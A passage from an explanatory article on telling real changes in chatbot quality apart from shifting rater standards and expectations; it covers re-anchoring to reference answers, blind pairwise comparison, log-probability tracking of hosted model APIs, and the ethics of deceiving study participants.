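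The correction reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. Afterwards, three still did and one appeared to be getting better. A company using the method to detect changes in quality would still have investigated four models whose versions had not changed, although changes in how they were served could explain some of these trends.

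Re-anchoring removes any change that affects the references and the product equally, whatever caused it. On Arena, the reference models answered new prompts. Harder prompts could therefore have lowered every model's ratings, and the correction would have removed that effect too. Chen and colleagues note that fixed pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter anchor because they also keep the task the same.

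The saved reference answers should be close to the product's answers in quality. If raters raise their threshold from 60 points to 65, they will reject an answer worth 62 that they used to accept, but their verdicts on answers worth 40 or 90 won't change. A reference set made up only of excellent answers would miss the shift. The company should also choose questions whose answers don't change, because raters would be right to reject a reference answer that names a prime minister who has since left office. It also needs enough references that regular raters don't start to recognise them.

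References are also useful when all the ratings come from one period. In METR's study, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written reference solutions, so METR treated 68% as full marks. On this scale, an AI whose solutions they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Without the references, the maintainers' strictness would have looked like a weakness of the AI.

**Asking which answer is better.** A company can ask people each month to compare its current product blind with the same frozen model, instead of correcting absolute ratings. A rise in people's threshold for an acceptable answer should have little effect on which answer they choose, as was the case on Arena in 2024. But if the product wins 60% of the comparisons, the company still doesn't know whether either answer was good enough. Chen and colleagues suggest asking each time which answer is better and whether each one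 is acceptable.

Careless or dishonest voters can still distort rankings based on relative votes. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) found that if 10% of votes are of poor quality, a model can move by up to five places on a leaderboard. Hiding names offers limited protection against people who want to promote one model, because they may recognise its style.

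### Checking whether the system has changed

Re-anchoring can show that ratings of a product have fallen more than ratings of the references, but the company still has to find out what changed. To do that, it needs a dated record of the exact model version, the hidden instructions, the limits on reasoning and answer length, and the app version. A model's public name is not enough, because providers can change what the name refers to. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that developers should test such updates before using them, as they would any other change to software they depend on.

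People outside the provider can't inspect its records, but they can regularly send the same questions to the model. *GardenBench* (2026) describes a small set of tests that its researchers run every day. In a trial run, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell slightly from 26 to 27 July 2026, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests a connection, but other models' scores also moved from day to day, so the drop could have been due to chance.

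*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) shows how noisy such tests can be. Its researchers gave one hosted model the same physics task ten times at each time point. The average score was 63%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. They found no long-term decline, but scores varied with the time of day and the day of the week. Tests on Monday morning and Saturday night could therefore give different results even if the provider had not updated the model.

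With that much variation, the average of ten runs has a margin of error of about 16 points, if the runs are independent. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall would require about 420 runs each before and after the suspected change, spread over the same hours and weekdays.

**Looking at probabilities instead of answers.** Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a much cheaper test. They send a model the letter "x", ask for a single token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, because servers process several users' requests together and different requests may go to different chips. The researchers therefore repeat the request and compare the averages from two periods:

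*S* = average over all tokens of |mean log probability in period 1 − mean log probability in period 2|

For example, if one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.58 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, *S* is (0.08 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.09. To check whether this could be chance, the researchers shuffle the measurements between the two periods many times and recalculate *S* each time. If almost none of the shuffles gives an *S* of 0.09 or more, the system has probably changed.

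In tests on altered copies of open models, the method could detect a single step of further training. Running it every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a test of 100 algebra questions. Chauvin and colleagues used it to monitor 189 hosted models hourly for more than four months. It flagged 36 likely changes at six of the ten providers, a little over one per model per year of monitoring.

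The method does not show whether a change made the answers better or worse, and either a new chip or a new model could trigger it. It also works only where the provider reveals the probabilities. Providers did so for 23% of the reachable models on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models.

Frequent testing also creates false alarms. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes the task as a trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year if it ran every hour, so a continuous monitor needs a much lower rate.

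All these tests have to reach the model the same way the users who complain do. Tests that connected directly to Claude would have missed the spring 2026 faults in Claude Code, so a company should also run its fixed tests through the app, with its customers' settings.

### Which control removes which cause

| Control | What it removes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning version and description separately | Effect of the description | Participants guessing the purpose of the study |
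| Hiding names | Effects of names and reputation | Recognisable style, rising standards |
| Sham or active control | Belief in having AI help | Different expectations of the systems compared |
| Adjusting for expectations | Some differences in expectation | Noisy answers, generous raters |
| Measuring time or errors | Opinions about quality | Changes in how people use the system |
| Re-anchoring | Shifts that affect all items equally | Shifts that affect only some kinds of answer |
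| Choosing between two answers | Most effects of a moving threshold | Careless votes, two unacceptable answers |
| Version records and fixed tests | Doubt about whether the system changed | Changes that the records and tests don't cover |

A company usually needs more than one of these methods. If ratings of its product and of saved answers fall by the same amount while scores on the fixed tests stay level, the raters have probably become stricter. If the product's ratings and test scores fall but ratings of the saved answers stay level, the product has probably got worse. Both can happen at once, and re-anchoring then shows how much of the fall is not due to stricter raters.

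None of these controls removes the effect of flattery, because the praise is part of the answer. A blinded rater who enjoys praise will still prefer the model that gives it. To measure this effect, researchers would have to add or remove the praise and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. The controls also can't make volunteers representative of all users. If annoyed customers leave before the survey, neither hiding the names nor re-anchoring can recover their ratings.

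### The cost of deceiving people

The four-group design requires researchers to lie to half of the participants. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) argue in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* that this is worse than ordinary blinding, in which researchers withhold information but say nothing false. People can't give fully informed consent to a study that misleads them about its methods, and telling them the truth afterwards doesn't change that.

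Miller and colleagues recommend "authorized deception", in which the consent form warns that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study and will explain the deception at the end. People who object to being deceived can then decline to take part. The warning could make participants suspicious and change their answers. One experiment found no such effect, but it had only 68 participants, all psychology students, who may expect deception anyway.

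A sham chatbot update usually carries smaller risks than a sham medical treatment, but a company's customers have not volunteered for an experiment. A false announcement may lead them to pay for a subscription or rely on the chatbot for something important. The company should therefore test sham updates on recruited volunteers who have agreed to possible deception.

The company can also run the test without lying. It randomly assigns the versions within two sets of volunteers, telling one set which version they have and the other only that it could be either. If the new version scores 1.0 point higher in the first set and 0.4 higher in the second, knowing the version accounts for about 0.6 points of the gain. This is less precise than the four-group design, because people who don't know their version will still guess.

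### Whether expectation belongs to the product

In everyday life, people choose a chatbot by name, read about it and know when it has been updated, so a company could argue that their expectations are part of the experience it sells. Miller and colleagues make a related point about medicine, where the conditions for groups that receive accurate information are closer to ordinary treatment than those in a blinded trial.

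The argument is sound if the company wants to predict how satisfied its customers will be after a launch. In the example at the start of the section, the full one-point difference is the best estimate, because customers will get both the new model and the announcement. But engineers deciding whether to keep a change to the model need to know the 0.35 points that came from the system. A buyer who plans to offer the chatbot to staff under the buyer's own brand also needs this figure, because the staff will never see the original name.

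Satisfaction is also a poor guide when people need an answer to be right. If a famous name makes patients trust medical advice more, they may feel better about it, but the advice is no more accurate. They may even be worse off if they trust it too much to check it.

Chen and colleagues likewise advise against removing all drift when standards rise over time, because users' needs may really have grown and a measure of current satisfaction should reflect that. They recommend reporting both the raw and the re-anchored ratings. In the re-anchoring example, the company would report that acceptance fell from 84% to 78%, but rose to 87% by January's standard. The raw figure matters for keeping customers, and the re-anchored figure for judging the engineers' work.

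How long a belief lasts also affects how much it is worth to the company. Researchers could measure this by asking the same four groups to rate the system again after three months. If the averages were then 5.0 and 5.1 for the old version and 5.3 and 5.5 for the new one, the system would still add 0.35 points, but the belief would add only 0.15. The lasting gain from the launch would be half a point instead of a full point.
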